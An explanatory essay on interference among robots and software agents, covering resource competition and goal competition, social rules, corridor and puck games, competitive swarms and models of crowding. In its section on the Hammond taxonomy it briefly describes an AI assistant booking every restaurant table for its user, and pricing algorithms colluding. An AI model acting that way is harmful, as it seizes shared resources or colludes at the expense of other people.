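# Goal competition and resource competition among multiple agents, and how learned social rules reduce their costs

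## Two ways agents get in each other's way

When several agents (robots, vehicles, computer programs) share an environment, what one does changes what the others can do. A group can cover more ground than a single agent, and it can finish a job after one of its members breaks down. But its members also obstruct each other, which roboticists call interference, and in a large enough group this can outweigh the benefit of the extra members. Interference has two different causes, and a remedy for one can be useless against the other.

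Suppose two robots both have to reach a spot on the far side of a wall, and the only door is wide enough for one. They arrive at the same time. Each treats the other as an obstacle, backs off, turns, tries again, and meets the other in the doorway again. Their tasks don't conflict. If either went first, both would get through, and a wider door would remove the problem.

Two robots are in a large room with pucks all over the floor. One has to gather every puck in the left-hand corner, the other in the right-hand corner. The first robot drops a puck on its pile and drives off. The second finds the puck there and carries it across the room, and some time later the first carries it back. The robots may never touch. They already have all the space they can use, and a bigger room would only make the trips longer.

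The doorway jam really happened, and on a larger scale, whereas the puck-carriers are an illustration. According to the textbook chapter *Multi-agents*, the computer scientist Maja Matarić placed up to 20 identical robots at random on one side of a partition and gave them all the same goal on the other side. A door in the partition let one robot through at a time. Each robot had two behaviours, moving towards the goal and avoiding obstacles. Other robots counted as obstacles, so those that reached the door spent most of their time dodging each other. With more robots, the jam grew and the whole group took longer to get through.

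### Resource competition and goal competition

Matarić's MIT doctoral thesis, *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior* (1994), defines interference as any influence that opposes or blocks an agent's goal-driven behaviour. The block can be partial, so a robot that swerves and loses two seconds has experienced interference, as has a robot stuck in the door.

She then divides interference by its cause. Resource competition is interference "caused by multiplicity", which occurs when several agents need the same space, information or objects, as at the doorway. It can happen even when the agents are identical. Goal competition arises from a conflict between the agents' goals, as with the two puck piles.

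Agents with identical goals can still compete, most obviously for physical space. The paper *Mathematical model of foraging in a group of robots* traces interference in a group of identical robots to competition for space between "spatially extended" machines, which cannot occupy the same spot. Identical goals can make this interference worse by bringing agents to the same place at the same time. Matarić's learning robots, for example, had an internal clock that sent them home to rest at "night", so the whole group had reason to converge on one corner of the floor at once.

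Matarić's list of resources does not include energy, but energy fits the definition when battery-powered robots depend on one charging point. Each detour around another robot also drains the battery a little, so a shortage of space contributes to a shortage of energy. Information is a stranger item, since one robot's knowledge of where the pucks are does not leave less of it for the others. The scarce resource is more likely the means of sharing information. A radio channel or a telephone line can carry only so many messages in a given time, so one agent's message can delay another's.

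Matarić argues that agents that share a high-level goal can compete over goals as well as resources, because their subgoals at a given moment can interfere with each other. She calls such agents "functionally heterogeneous" and gives the members of a family as an example. To extend her example, suppose two parents both want a well-run household, but one starts cooking dinner in the kitchen that the other has just emptied to paint. They share an ultimate aim, but their subgoals conflict until one of them finishes.

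So goal competition can arise even among agents with a common purpose. By her account, agents avoid it only if they run in lockstep, all executing exactly the same program at each point in time. Few useful groups work like that. For example, a robot carrying a puck home and a robot setting out to find one run the same program but are at different places in it.

Matarić expects groups with differing goals to have more complicated problems than crowding. She mentions goal clobbering (a term from research on automated planning for a step that undoes a result already achieved), deadlocks, in which each agent waits for another to act, and oscillations, in which the world alternates between two states, as the puck did between two corners. These symptoms don't reliably identify the cause, because agents with the same goal can also deadlock, as when two robots at a door each wait for the other to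 go first. Comparing what each agent stands to gain from each outcome is a better way to tell the two kinds of competition apart.

### Why Matarić set goal competition aside

Matarić concentrated on resource competition because handling goal competition takes a lot of computation. To avoid a clash of goals, an agent usually has to predict what the others are trying to do, which requires a model of each of them, and the computation scales poorly with the size of the group. She left goal competition mainly to distributed artificial intelligence, which studied negotiation and coordination among more elaborate software agents, usually in noise-free settings.

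Matarić's arithmetic for a central planner, a single controller that keeps track of the whole group, shows how quickly the number of states grows. If each of *a* agents can be in *s* different states, the group can be in *s*^*a* states. Four yes-or-no conditions described the situation of one of her learning robots: whether it had a puck, whether it was at home, whether it was night, and whether another robot was near. One robot can therefore be in 16 states, four robots together in 65,536, and twenty in about 10^24. A robot that tried to track the exact state of every companion would face the same count. Cruder models are possible, and Matarić's argument is a judgement about groups of physical robots with noisy sensors. It does not prove that modelling others never helps.

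She also doubted that social life needs such models as often as people assume. She cited research on young children, who interact socially before they can model other minds, and on monkey species that cooperate in complex ways, apparently without such models. She began with robots that had no models of each other, to see how much they could do.

This was workable because all her robots lived in the same world and had the same goals, which in practice meant the same built-in behaviours. A designer who knows that every robot follows the same rules can build that expectation into the rules, so no robot has to work it out for itself. Robots with the same goals also have less reason to cheat or desert. They did need one social ability, to tell other robots from everything else around them. The robots in the first doorway trial in effect lacked it, because they reacted to another robot as they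 would to a wall.

Making the robots homogeneous reduced goal competition but did not eliminate it, and Matarić claims only to have minimised it. Her robots did not all do the same thing at the same time, so by her definition their subgoals could still conflict. Using homogeneous robots also limits her experiments to agents that one designer built with the same goals. A rule that works among such agents may fail among agents that could gain by breaking it.

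### Foraging, reinforcement learning and credit assignment

Most of this work uses foraging, in which robots search an area for objects, usually pucks, and carry them to a home region. In *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems*, Matarić (1996) writes that she chose foraging because it is not trivial, has models in biology, and needs behaviours her earlier work had already supplied, such as avoiding, dispersing, searching and homing. Foraging also suits the study of interference because one robot can do it alone. An experimenter can measure what a robot achieves by itself and then how that changes when other robots are present, which is impossible with a task that needs at least two robots.

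Matarić's robots learned to forage by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent learns by trial and error what to do in each situation. The agent repeatedly observes its situation, chooses an action, receives a number as reward or punishment, and adjusts its estimate of how good that action is in that situation. The result is a policy, a mapping from situations to actions. A foraging robot should learn, for instance, to head home when it has a puck and to keep searching when it has none. Nobody tells the robot the right action, so learning depends on whether the reward arrives in time and can be traced to the action that earned it.

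Credit assignment is the problem of working out what earned a reward. It is difficult partly because the reward may come long after the action that earned it. Matarić traces the first statement of the problem to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which had to learn to value a move that only later led to a triple jump. Having several agents adds another difficulty, because a reward for the group does not show which member deserved it.

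Matarić (1997) describes a later experiment that shows the difficulty with only two robots. The six-legged robots had to push a box to a bright light, and the box was too large for either to push there alone. Each robot could sense the light's direction and rough distance, but not its partner or the box's angle. When the box moved closer to the light, it was unclear which robot should receive the reward, and Matarić asks whether one might even be "undoing the work of the other". She had the robots share their sensor readings by radio and take turns choosing an action for both, so that each could connect the outcome with a known pair of actions. Both robots learned the desired policy in over 85% of the trials, after 7.3 minutes on average.

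The box-pushers all had the same goal, and they undid work only because of what they could not sense. An observer who saw only the box moving back and forth might well have thought they disagreed about where it should go.

### What social rules might achieve

A social rule governs how an agent behaves towards other agents. Following it may put the agent at an immediate disadvantage, but it benefits the group and, on average, its members. The simplest example is yielding, where a robot stops or steps aside so that another can go first. Another is announcing where the pucks are. Matarić says such rules are meant to direct behaviour away from individual greed and towards the efficiency of the whole group, and she defines them as applying to both goal and resource competition.

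An agent that learns only from its own reward has little reason to learn to yield or to make announcements. Yielding delays the robot's next reward and may prevent it, while an announcement brings the announcer no reward. The benefit comes later, if at all, when all the robots can move more freely, and the robot cannot connect that benefit to having stopped. This is again a credit assignment problem. Matarić told *Discover* (Zimmer 1995) that it is always in your own interest to go, but "if everybody feels that way, then nobody gets through". A robot may also let the others yield and never yield itself. Matarić calls such agents deserters, and notes that societies can contain them because the link between individual and collective benefit is rarely direct.

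Social rules may reduce the harm competition does, and may sometimes even make it an advantage to have other agents around. The doorway experiment offers some evidence for the first claim. *Multi-agents* describes a second trial in which the robots could recognise each other and followed a rule when they met. Each robot stopped and waited for a fixed time, and if the way was still blocked, it turned left and then headed for its goal again. The jams shrank, and the 20 robots got through faster than in the first trial. But they still took about as long as one robot would have needed to go back and forth through the door 20 times, so working as a group gave them no advantage.

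Under a different rule, the robots still moved away from each other, but each also tried to head the way most of the others were heading, which it knew because every robot broadcast its direction by radio. The robots fell into single file, although nobody had programmed them to queue, and they finished sooner. Four of Matarić's robots later learned to yield and to share the location of pucks while foraging, and Zimmer reports that they brought home the pucks twice as fast with these "social graces" as without them.

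The herd's speed doubled in a comparison between a group with rules and a group without them, so the result does not establish the more ambitious half of the claim, that company is an advantage. In the strong sense, that is true only if output per robot rises as robots join, which is what "synergy" means from here on. Matarić uses the word more loosely, for a group that achieves its goals with little interference, but she also had the stronger possibility in mind. She writes that the presence of others would ideally speed up individual learning, and she thought this possible only where agents gain from each other's experience and follow mutually beneficial rules.

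Her 1994 robots had no such rules. In groups of three and four, each robot took longer to settle on a policy when more robots were learning at once. The one exception she found was dispersion, the behaviour of moving away from neighbours. The robots learned it faster and more accurately in a crowd, presumably because a robot with plenty of room seldom gets to practise it.

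## How to tell the two kinds of competition apart

Two thought experiments distinguish resource competition from goal competition in most cases. In the plenty test, we suppose that whatever the agents need becomes plentiful while their goals stay the same. If they would still obstruct each other, they are in goal competition. The failure test is whether an agent benefits from the other's failure itself, which indicates goal competition, or only from the resources that failure frees up.

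### Applying the tests

The doorway jam is resource competition by the plenty test, because a wider door would end it. The puck-carriers are in goal competition. Each has to gather every puck in its own corner, so they would raid each other's piles even with a thousand extra pucks.

The robots' goals conflict because each wants every puck in its own corner. If each needed only ten, a room with fifty pucks would satisfy both, and their competition would be over a resource. So the plenty test works only if we know exactly what each agent wants, and we can't learn that just by watching two robots take pucks from each other.

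The failure test gives the same answers here. A robot waiting at a door gains if the robot ahead of it breaks down somewhere else, because the door is then free. But it would gain just as much if that robot had already gone through and reached its goal. For the puck-carriers, a puck on the right-hand pile is a success for one robot and a failure for the other, so each gains when the other fails.

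The conflict between the parents who want to cook and paint in the same kitchen is harder to classify. It is goal competition by Matarić's definition, which is based on where the interference comes from. But both tests point to resource competition, because a second kitchen would end the conflict and neither parent gains from the other's failure. The tests are more useful for choosing a remedy because they are based on what would end the conflict, and these parents need only another room or a timetable.

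### The corridor game

Suppose two robots meet head-on in a corridor that has room for one. Each can go or yield. If both go, they get stuck and lose 20 seconds each. If one goes and the other backs into a side passage, the first loses nothing and the second loses 4 seconds. If both yield, they wait for each other, then start again, and lose 6 seconds each. The numbers are invented for illustration. A robot's own delay is:

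| | The other robot goes | The other robot yields |
|---|---|---|
| **It goes** | 20 seconds | 0 seconds |
| **It yields** | 4 seconds | 6 seconds |

Each robot minimizes its delay by doing the opposite of what the other does. If the other robot goes, yielding causes a delay of 4 seconds, rather than the 20 caused by going. If the other robot yields, going causes no delay, while yielding causes a delay of 6 seconds. So there are two stable outcomes, or equilibria, one for each choice of who goes first. In each, neither robot can reduce its delay by changing only its own action.

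In *Coordination & Anti-Coordination Games*, Jost describes this type of game as having two stable outcomes, which the two players rank in opposite order, and a third equilibrium, in which both choose at random with the same probability. His example is Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

The random equilibrium matters because two identical robots without a rule have no way of knowing which of them should go first. Suppose the other robot goes with probability *p*. Going then costs 20*p* seconds on average. Yielding costs 4*p* + 6(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 6 − 2*p*. If either action were cheaper, a robot would always choose it, so both robots keep randomising only if the two costs are equal:

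20*p* = 6 − 2*p*, so *p* = 3/11.

Each robot therefore goes about 27% of the time and loses 60/11, or about 5.5, seconds per meeting, which is about 10.9 seconds for the pair. Most of this time is lost to hesitation, because both robots yield in 53% of meetings and both go in only 7%.

A designer could choose a better probability, but even the best one for the pair, 2/11, only reduces the loss to about 5.3 seconds each. A rule that gives the robots different roles reduces it much further. If northbound robots always go first, for example, the pair loses 4 seconds in total, or an average of 2 seconds each if each robot is northbound half the time. The rule also needs no enforcement, because a robot that breaks it while the other follows it only adds to its own delay.

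The robots save time because they have different roles. If a rule required every robot to yield, the pair would lose 12 seconds per meeting, which is worse than randomising.

Matarić was wary of applying game theory to her robots. She pointed out that it deals with rational agents that can evaluate their strategies, whereas her robots had noisy sensors, inconsistent rewards and poor models of the world or none. In game theory, interference is part of a competitor's strategy, but among her robots it mostly came from needing the same space. Still, the corridor arithmetic is useful as a benchmark even if no robot ever does it. (With many robots and several routes, the corridor becomes a congestion game, in which the cost of a route depends on how many agents use it.)

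### One puck, two corners

Now suppose two robots want the same puck in different corners. The puck earns 10 points a day for the robot whose corner it is in. If both fight over it, each has it half the time, earning 5 points a day, but uses 3 points' worth of battery carrying it back, which leaves 2 points each. If only one fights, that robot gets 10 points and the other gets nothing.

No rule can give both robots what they want here, because there are only 10 points to divide and a point that goes to one robot can't go to the other. In the corridor, both robots get through, one of them slightly late. A rule can still prevent the robots from losing points by fighting. If they take turns having the puck for a day, they get 5 points each on average instead of 2, ignoring the points lost on the single trip between corners.

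But this rule is harder to keep. A robot that keeps fighting while the other respects the rule gets 10 points instead of 5. If the other robot fights, fighting back earns 2 points and giving in earns none. So fighting earns more points whatever the other robot does, and the rule needs support, such as a sanction.

This depends on how many points each robot loses in a fight. If each lost 8, two fighters would end up with −3 each, and giving in to a fighter would be better than fighting back. The incentives would have the same structure as in the corridor (biologists call this version the hawk-dove game). So we can't tell from the structure of the game which kind of competition caused it.

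### Swarms that gain from obstruction

In a contest, each side benefits directly when the other fails. *Competitive Multi-Swarm Systems* (Katz, 2023), a master's thesis at Bar-Ilan University, studied this with simulated swarms of small robots that foraged for pucks in the same two-by-two-metre arena. Each swarm had its own home base and tried to collect more pucks than the other. Adding pucks wouldn't end such a contest, because the winner is whichever swarm has more.

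Katz measures a swarm's success by its own utility minus that of its rivals. When two teammates meet, both lose foraging time, so the sooner they separate the better. When opponents meet, she assumes that whatever one robot gains the other loses. With two swarms, the difference in utility is then what a swarm earns from meetings among its own members, minus what its rival earns from meetings among the rival's own members, plus twice what the swarm gains from meetings with the rival. The last term is doubled because the swarm's gain is an equal loss for the rival. A robot can therefore help its swarm by wasting an opponent's time, even if it collects fewer pucks itself.

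When a robot met another, it could turn towards the emptiest direction, which Katz calls flight, or drive at the other robot to hold it up, which she calls fight. When both swarms always fought their opponents, they collected very few pucks. When one swarm fought and the other fled, the fleeing swarm collected more at low densities, but the fighting swarm collected more at high densities, even though it spent more of its time in collisions.

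Katz then let the robots in one swarm learn which response to use, separately for teammates and opponents. They trained for 50 minutes and then played a ten-minute game against a swarm that always fled. At every density, more than 99% had learned to avoid their teammates. The share that had learned to attack opponents rose with crowding, from none with six robots in the arena to 37.6% with 30 and 77.8% with 50.

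So the robots learned opposite responses to a robot in their way, depending on whose side it was on. But the swarms' goals were just as opposed with six robots as with fifty, and with six there was no fighting. Peaceful behaviour is therefore weak evidence that goals are compatible, since it may only mean that obstruction isn't worth the time.

Opposed goals didn't always reduce total output. In many cases the two swarms together collected more pucks when one attacked the other than when they avoided each other. Katz doesn't fully explain this. She found that when a learning swarm faced attackers, some of its robots kept the attackers busy while others foraged in the emptier part of the arena. Something similar may have happened in these cases.

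These results come only from simulation. The robots learned from the time they spent foraging and in collisions, and Katz acknowledges that she hasn't proved how this relates to the number of pucks collected. The scoring also makes the two swarms' goals opposed, since two scores that are each "mine minus yours" add up to zero. A swarm that only needed 25 pucks would have no such reason to obstruct its neighbour. The experiments therefore show what robots learn when their goals are opposed, without showing that sharing an arena makes them opposed.

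### Schelling's games and the Hammond taxonomy

The economist Thomas Schelling classified games by how much the players' interests agree. In pure coordination, the players rank the outcomes in the same order and only have to match their actions. In pure conflict, one player's gain is the other's loss. Mixed-motive games lie in between, and Schelling thought most human dealings were like this.

Whether agents compete over resources or goals doesn't determine whether their game is one of pure coordination, pure conflict or mixed motives. In the corridor game, both robots benefit from avoiding the 20-second jam, but each does better by going first, so the game is mixed-motive. If the designer instead rewarded both robots for keeping their *total* delay short, it wouldn't matter to either robot which went first, and the game would be pure coordination even though space was just as limited. The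 puck game is pure conflict if fighting carries no penalty, but it becomes mixed-motive if the penalty is large, because both robots then benefit from avoiding it.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give a more recent classification in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They sort the failures of groups of AI agents by the agents' objectives and by whether cooperation is desirable. *Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same objective. *Conflict* is a failure to cooperate among agents whose objectives differ but overlap. *Collusion* is cooperation where we would rather have competition, as when sellers' pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high. They leave out the case where cooperation is desirable but the agents' objectives are completely opposed, because no agent can then gain without another losing.

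Hammond and colleagues use the term "identical goals" differently from Matarić. They would call her identical goals symmetric. Two agents that both want the same prize have symmetric goals, but they disagree about who should win it. Hammond and colleagues use "identical" for the goals of teammates who win together or not at all. So if each robot at a doorway cares only about its own progress, Matarić would call the jam resource competition, while Hammond and colleagues would call it conflict.

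They define conflict as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that isn't on the Pareto frontier, meaning that at least one agent could do better without any other doing worse. In the corridor, conflict occurs when both robots go and lose 20 seconds each. It also occurs when both wait and lose 6 seconds each, since both would be better off if one of them went. Any waste counts as conflict, whatever its cause, but two robots with opposed goals that divided a puck's time without waste would not be in conflict in this sense.

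Hammond and colleagues illustrate miscoordination with a driving experiment. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Together, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Both drivers were trying to make way, and each rule works if everyone follows it. The result shows how much damage mismatched rules can do, but the experimenters created the mismatch, so we can't infer how often one would occur in practice.

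They expect miscoordination to become less common as AI agents get better at communicating and reasoning about each other. But conflict may get worse, because more capable agents may be better at pursuing their own interests at the group's expense. In one of their examples, an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This is resource competition by both tests, because more tables would solve the problem and keeping other diners from eating is not part of the assistant's goal. A faster assistant would still make the shortage worse.

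### Hard cases

Scarce food is the most important case that is hard to classify. Suppose two robots each need ten units of energy to last the night, and only ten units exist. More energy would end the competition, and each robot gains from the other running down only because that leaves it more energy. So this is resource competition by both tests. But only one robot can last the night, whatever rule they follow.

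Energy that one robot has taken is gone, whereas a corridor is free again a few seconds after a robot uses it. Katz proves that a contest among any number of swarms is constant-sum if the total to be collected is fixed and the contest lasts until everything is gone, so a gain for one swarm has to come from the others. In such a shortage, agents with compatible goals can have much the same incentives as agents with opposed ones, and in some simulations learning agents have become aggressive when food ran short. Conflict can also occur when there is enough to share. Hammond and colleagues note that a resource can often be split in several ways, and that conflict may follow if the parties make inconsistent demands, as when two agents each insist on 60% of it.

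Suppose the two robots in the corridor have different deadlines. One has a nearly flat battery, so each second of delay costs it five times as much as it costs the other. It would be better overall for the other robot to yield, because yielding would cost it 4 and would cost the urgent robot 20. But multiplying all of one robot's costs by five doesn't change which action is better for it, so both outcomes are still stable, including the one in which the urgent robot waits. In the random equilibrium, each robot still goes with probability 3/11, so the urgent robot gives way as often as the other. A rule that lets the more urgent robot go first would correct this, provided the robots can tell which one that is and don't exaggerate their urgency.

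Cases with fixed deadlines are harder to classify. If both robots must get through the corridor within three seconds, the one that yields for four seconds fails, and no rule can prevent that. A second corridor would still solve the problem, so this is still resource competition. But time in the corridor is now like the energy, because what one robot uses is no longer available to the other.

The same rule can also burden agents unequally. If northbound robots always go first, a robot that is always heading south when it meets others loses 400 seconds over a hundred meetings, while the robots it meets lose nothing. The southbound robot would lose about 545 seconds under the random equilibrium, so even a robot that always yields is better off with the rule.

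That stops being true if the side passage is far enough away. Suppose a robot that yields to one that goes loses 10 seconds instead of 4, and the other delays stay the same. Robots that randomise would go with probability 3/8 and lose 7.5 seconds each on average. The rule still helps the pair, which loses 10 seconds in total instead of 15. But the robot that always yields loses 10 seconds per meeting, 2.5 more than it would without the rule. If the robots took turns yielding, each would lose 5 seconds on average, and both would be better off than without a rule.

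The robot that always yields can't do better by breaking the rule on its own, because if both robots go, it loses 20 seconds. A rule can therefore be stable and good for the group as a whole even though one of the agents following it would be better off with no rule.

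## How output changes as agents are added

The corridor game measures how much two robots lose in one meeting. A group's total loss also depends on how often its members meet, which depends mostly on how crowded they are.

### Group density

Matarić defines group density as the sum of all the agents' footprints divided by the space available to them. An agent's footprint is the area in which it influences others. A robot's footprint depends on its size, how it moves and how far its sensors reach, so it is usually larger than the robot.

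*Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems*, by Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg, gives measurements for small robots in a round arena with a radius of 40 cm. Each robot moved at 8 cm per second and detected objects across a width of 14 cm. If we treat a robot's footprint as a circle 14 cm across, it covers about 154 square centimetres of the arena's 5,027. Six robots then have a density of 6 × 154 / 5,027, or about 18%, and two have a density of about 6%.

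The same measurements give a rough estimate of how often the robots meet. A moving robot sweeps 8 × 14 = 112 square centimetres per second, so it meets any given object about every 45 seconds. With five other robots present, it meets one of them about every 9 seconds, or a little more often in practice because the others move too. Going from six robots to twelve more than doubles how often each robot meets another, since there are then eleven others instead of five. The number of pairs that could meet rises from 15 to 66.

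Suppose each meeting delays a robot by 5.5 seconds, as in the corridor without a rule. With one companion, the robot loses about 11% of its time, and with five it loses 38%. If a rule shortens the delay to 2 seconds, the losses are 4% and 18%. The rule therefore saves three times as much of each robot's time in the larger group. Matarić notes more generally that density determines how much greedy behaviour an agent can get away with.

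Density also changes during a task. Suppose three of the six robots arrive home together, and home takes up a tenth of the arena. The density is then about 92% at home and 10% elsewhere, although the average is still 18%. Matarić suggests tracking density throughout a task to find the parts that need social rules. In this example, a rule about who enters home first would be much more useful than a rule for meetings in the open. Lerman and colleagues note that earlier experiments with foraging robots found the most interference near home.

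The space can also be non-physical, such as time on a telephone line. A call's footprint is its length, so ten three-minute calls in an hour give a density of 50%.

Spreading robots over a larger arena can reduce output even when it reduces interference. *Adaptive Repulsive Pheromone Clustering for Foraging Robot Swarms* (2026) compared three search methods in arenas of different sizes, and all three took longer in larger arenas because the robots had further to travel and came across objects less often. Each 2-by-2-metre increase in arena size added an average of 404 seconds with the paper's proposed method and 519 seconds with a rival method.

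### A simple model of crowding

The following model is an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose an agent working alone produces one unit of work per hour, and each companion costs it a share *c* of its time. In a group of *N*, each agent produces 1 − *c*(*N* − 1) units, and the group produces

*N*(1 − *c*(*N* − 1)).

| Agents | Group output if *c* = 0.05 | Group output if *c* = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
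| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 7.75 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 9.75 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 10.5 |

If *c* is 0.05, output peaks at 5.5 units with 10 or 11 agents. Twenty agents together produce only as much as one agent alone, and 21 produce nothing.

The peak comes so early because each new agent slows down all the others. The eighth agent produces 0.65 units but lowers the output of each of the other seven by 0.05, so the group gains only 0.30. The eleventh lowers the others' output by as much as it produces. The twelfth still produces 0.45, so an agent that counted only its own output would join, even though the group's output would fall by 0.10.

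A rule that halves *c* raises the output of ten agents from 5.5 to 7.75, and total output then peaks at 20 or 21 agents. But each agent still produces less whenever another is added. Even a rule that reduced *c* to zero would only give ten agents the output of ten agents working separately.

If each companion also brings a benefit *s*, for example by announcing where the pucks are, each agent produces 1 + (*s* − *c*)(*N* − 1), which rises with *N* only if *s* is greater than *c*. With *c* at 0.05 and *s* at 0.03, ten agents produce 8.2 units in total, compared with 5.5 without the benefit, but there is no synergy because each still produces less than an agent working alone. With *s* at 0.06, they produce 10.9 units.

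Comparing groups of the same size, such as Matarić's four foraging robots with and without social rules, can't show whether *c* is lower or *s* is higher. Testing for synergy requires groups of different sizes, or at minimum a single robot working alone to compare with the group.

If agents cost something, the best group is also smaller than the one with the highest output. *Guerrilla Performance Analysis for Robot Swarms* (Hamann, Aust and Reina) recommends subtracting the cost of the robots before choosing a group size. If each agent in the first version of the model costs 0.2 units an hour, the best group has 8 or 9 agents instead of 10 or 11.

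The model's main weakness is that *c* stays the same however crowded the group is. Hamann and colleagues use a more flexible formula, which Neil Gunther developed for parallel computers. It puts a group's output, relative to that of one agent, at

*N* / (1 + *σ*(*N* − 1) + *κN*(*N* − 1)).

Here *σ* stands for the delay from queueing for something shared, and *κ* for the delay from keeping the agents coordinated. With queueing alone (*σ* at 0.05 and *κ* at zero), output keeps rising towards a limit of 20 as agents are added. With the same *σ* and a small coordination delay (*κ* at 0.005), output peaks at about 5.5 with 14 agents and then falls slowly. Hamann and colleagues say that the output of robot swarms usually has a peak, and suspect that experimenters who see only a steady rise tested too few robots or enlarged the arena along with the group.

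### Lerman and Galstyan's rate equations

Kristina Lerman and Aram Galstyan derived the cost of crowding from what foraging robots do. Lerman and colleagues divide the robots into four states: searching (*S* robots), carrying a puck home (*H*), avoiding another robot while searching (*A*), and avoiding another robot while carrying a puck home (*B*). The total, *N*, is constant. *M* is the number of pucks not yet delivered. Three rate equations give the average change in each number:

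d*S*/d*t* = −*pS*(*M* − *H* − *B*) − *rS*(*S* + *N*) + *H*/*T* + *A*/*τ*

d*H*/d*t* = *pS*(*M* − *H* − *B*) − *qH*(*H* + *N*) + *B*/*τ* − *H*/*T*

d*B*/d*t* = *qH*(*H* + *N*) − *B*/*τ*

In the first equation, searching robots find pucks at a rate that depends on *p* and on how many pucks have not been picked up, then stop searching and head home. Searching robots also meet other robots, at a rate set by *r*, and switch to avoiding them. The last two terms add the robots that return to searching after delivering a puck or avoiding another robot. The other two equations track the robots heading home, where *q* is the rate of meeting others. The number of undelivered pucks falls by *H*/*T* per second.

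The avoidance time, *τ*, is how long a robot takes to stop, turn and move off again. *T* is the time a robot needs to get home, and Lerman and colleagues assume that it grows with the group:

*T* = *T*₀(1 + *qτN*),

where *T*₀ is the time without any collisions. They set *T*₀ at 16 seconds, *τ* at 3 seconds and *q* at 0.08, twice the value of *r*, because home is more crowded. The trip home then takes about 35 seconds with five robots and 54 with ten, on top of the time robots spend in the avoiding state.

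We can use these values to roughly estimate the best group size early in the task, when there are so many pucks that searching takes almost no time. Deliveries are then fastest with about four robots. Halving the avoidance time doubles the best number to about eight, much as halving the loss from each meeting does in the simple model.

Lerman and colleagues solved the full equations numerically for 20 pucks. They let *τ* increase with group size because simulated robots that dodged one neighbour often had to dodge another. As the group grew, the time needed to collect all the pucks fell to a minimum and then rose. They show the best group size as the low point of a curve, without giving a number. Each robot's efficiency fell from the start, even while adding robots still made the group faster.

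They report that the model agrees well with simulations of one to ten robots, but they fitted it to the simulation data, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

The peak depends on the robots having to bring the pucks home. In *Mathematical model of foraging in a group of robots*, the group's performance kept improving with size when the robots only had to pick pucks up. The location of home may also matter. Ken Sugawara and coworkers, whose work Lerman and colleagues review, put home in the middle of the arena and found that the time needed was inversely proportional to the number of robots. Lerman and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to their robots' home being at the edge, which made it more crowded.

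### The Rosenfeld, Kaminka and Kraus trials

A central home does not always prevent crowding. In *A Study of Scalability Properties in Robotic Teams*, Rosenfeld, Kaminka and Kraus put home in the middle of a simulated field of about 5 by 5 metres, and most of their groups still had a peak in output. They compared eight coordination methods, using groups of 1 to 30 robots. Each group had nine minutes to collect up to 40 pucks, half of which moved around. They ran 100 trials for each combination of method and group size, or 24,000 in total.

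In one of the eight groups, the robots could drive through each other. Real robots can't do this, but it shows what a group could do if its members never competed for space. Only this group kept improving as robots were added, up to 30. Robots with no way of resolving a blockage did best with three robots, collecting about 21 pucks. Robots that randomly chose between pressing on and backing away did best with ten, collecting about 31. Ten robots that could drive through each other collected about 36, while ten that couldn't resolve blockages collected only 9.

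Even the ghosts collected fewer pucks per robot in larger groups. Most kinds of robot collected about 11 pucks when working alone, so ten robots would have collected about 110 if there had been enough pucks, but there were only 40. The ghosts still competed for pucks, and that competition accounts for most of the gap between 36 and 110. Among the robots that randomly pressed on or backed away, competition for space reduced the total by only about five more pucks.

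Rosenfeld and colleagues measured interference by counting all the time a robot spent dealing with collisions, including ones it only expected. Dani Goldberg and Matarić had earlier counted only the time robots spent colliding, which missed cases where robots never touched but lost a lot of time getting out of each other's way. With the broader measure, the average correlation between interference and productivity was −0.94, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

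Some correlation was bound to appear, because a robot can't forage while it is backing away from another. The measure also missed some losses, because one group of robots dropped their pucks for others to pick up, and Rosenfeld and colleagues couldn't count the time lost when nobody did. The correlation weakened to −0.80 among groups of two to six robots, where this happened most.

A second experiment gives better evidence that space was the cause. Pucks counted as delivered as soon as a robot picked them up, so the robots no longer had to meet at home, and every method tested kept improving up to 30 robots. Space also mattered when robots had to find the way out of a room. In a room 1.5 metres square with an exit wide enough for one robot, extra robots eventually slowed the search. When Rosenfeld and colleagues doubled the room's length and width and widened the exit, extra robots kept making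 the search faster.

Atasoy Bingöl, Töpfer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots*, found a similar difference with simulated robots that voted on whether a floor was mostly black or mostly white. When robots could not obstruct each other, larger groups were more accurate, though the improvement levelled off. When robots could obstruct each other, accuracy rose with group size and then fell. If there are several floors to judge, the solution is to divide the robots among them, and the paper gives a method that assigns each robot to the place where it would help most. In the simple model with *c* at 0.05, twenty agents at one site produce 1 unit, whereas ten at each of two separate sites produce a total of 11.

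The best group size therefore depends on the combination of robots, rules and space, and more recent work supports this. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) tested teams of 5, 10, 20 and 40 robots on a rescue task with 100 victims. The weaker coordination methods performed worse at every team size, and even 40 robots using them rescued only about a quarter of the victims. *Asymmetric physics enables efficient learning in quadrupedal robot swarms* (2026) tested four-legged robots in a maze. Robots using a controller trained without other robots were less likely to finish than those using the paper's own controller, and did especially badly in larger groups.

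### Sudden collapse near the peak

The curves so far show averages, which can be misleading near the peak. Kuckling, Luckey and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?*, looked at individual runs of three simulated systems. In one, robots pushed objects towards a goal, and performance was best with about six robots. With ten or more, the robots usually either delivered everything or got stuck in a jam, so the average described a result that rarely occurred.

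A simulated warehouse with robots hanging from rails behaved the same way. The number of robots reaching their destination rose in step with the number arriving in the warehouse, up to about 10,000 an hour. Around that point, a few of the 96 runs at each arrival rate jammed. More runs jammed at higher rates, until all of them did.

Jams can grow like this because a blocked robot also blocks others, so robots in a jam are not independent. Lerman and colleagues warn that equations based on averages can fail when agents' behaviour is strongly correlated, though they think this is unlikely among fairly independent agents.

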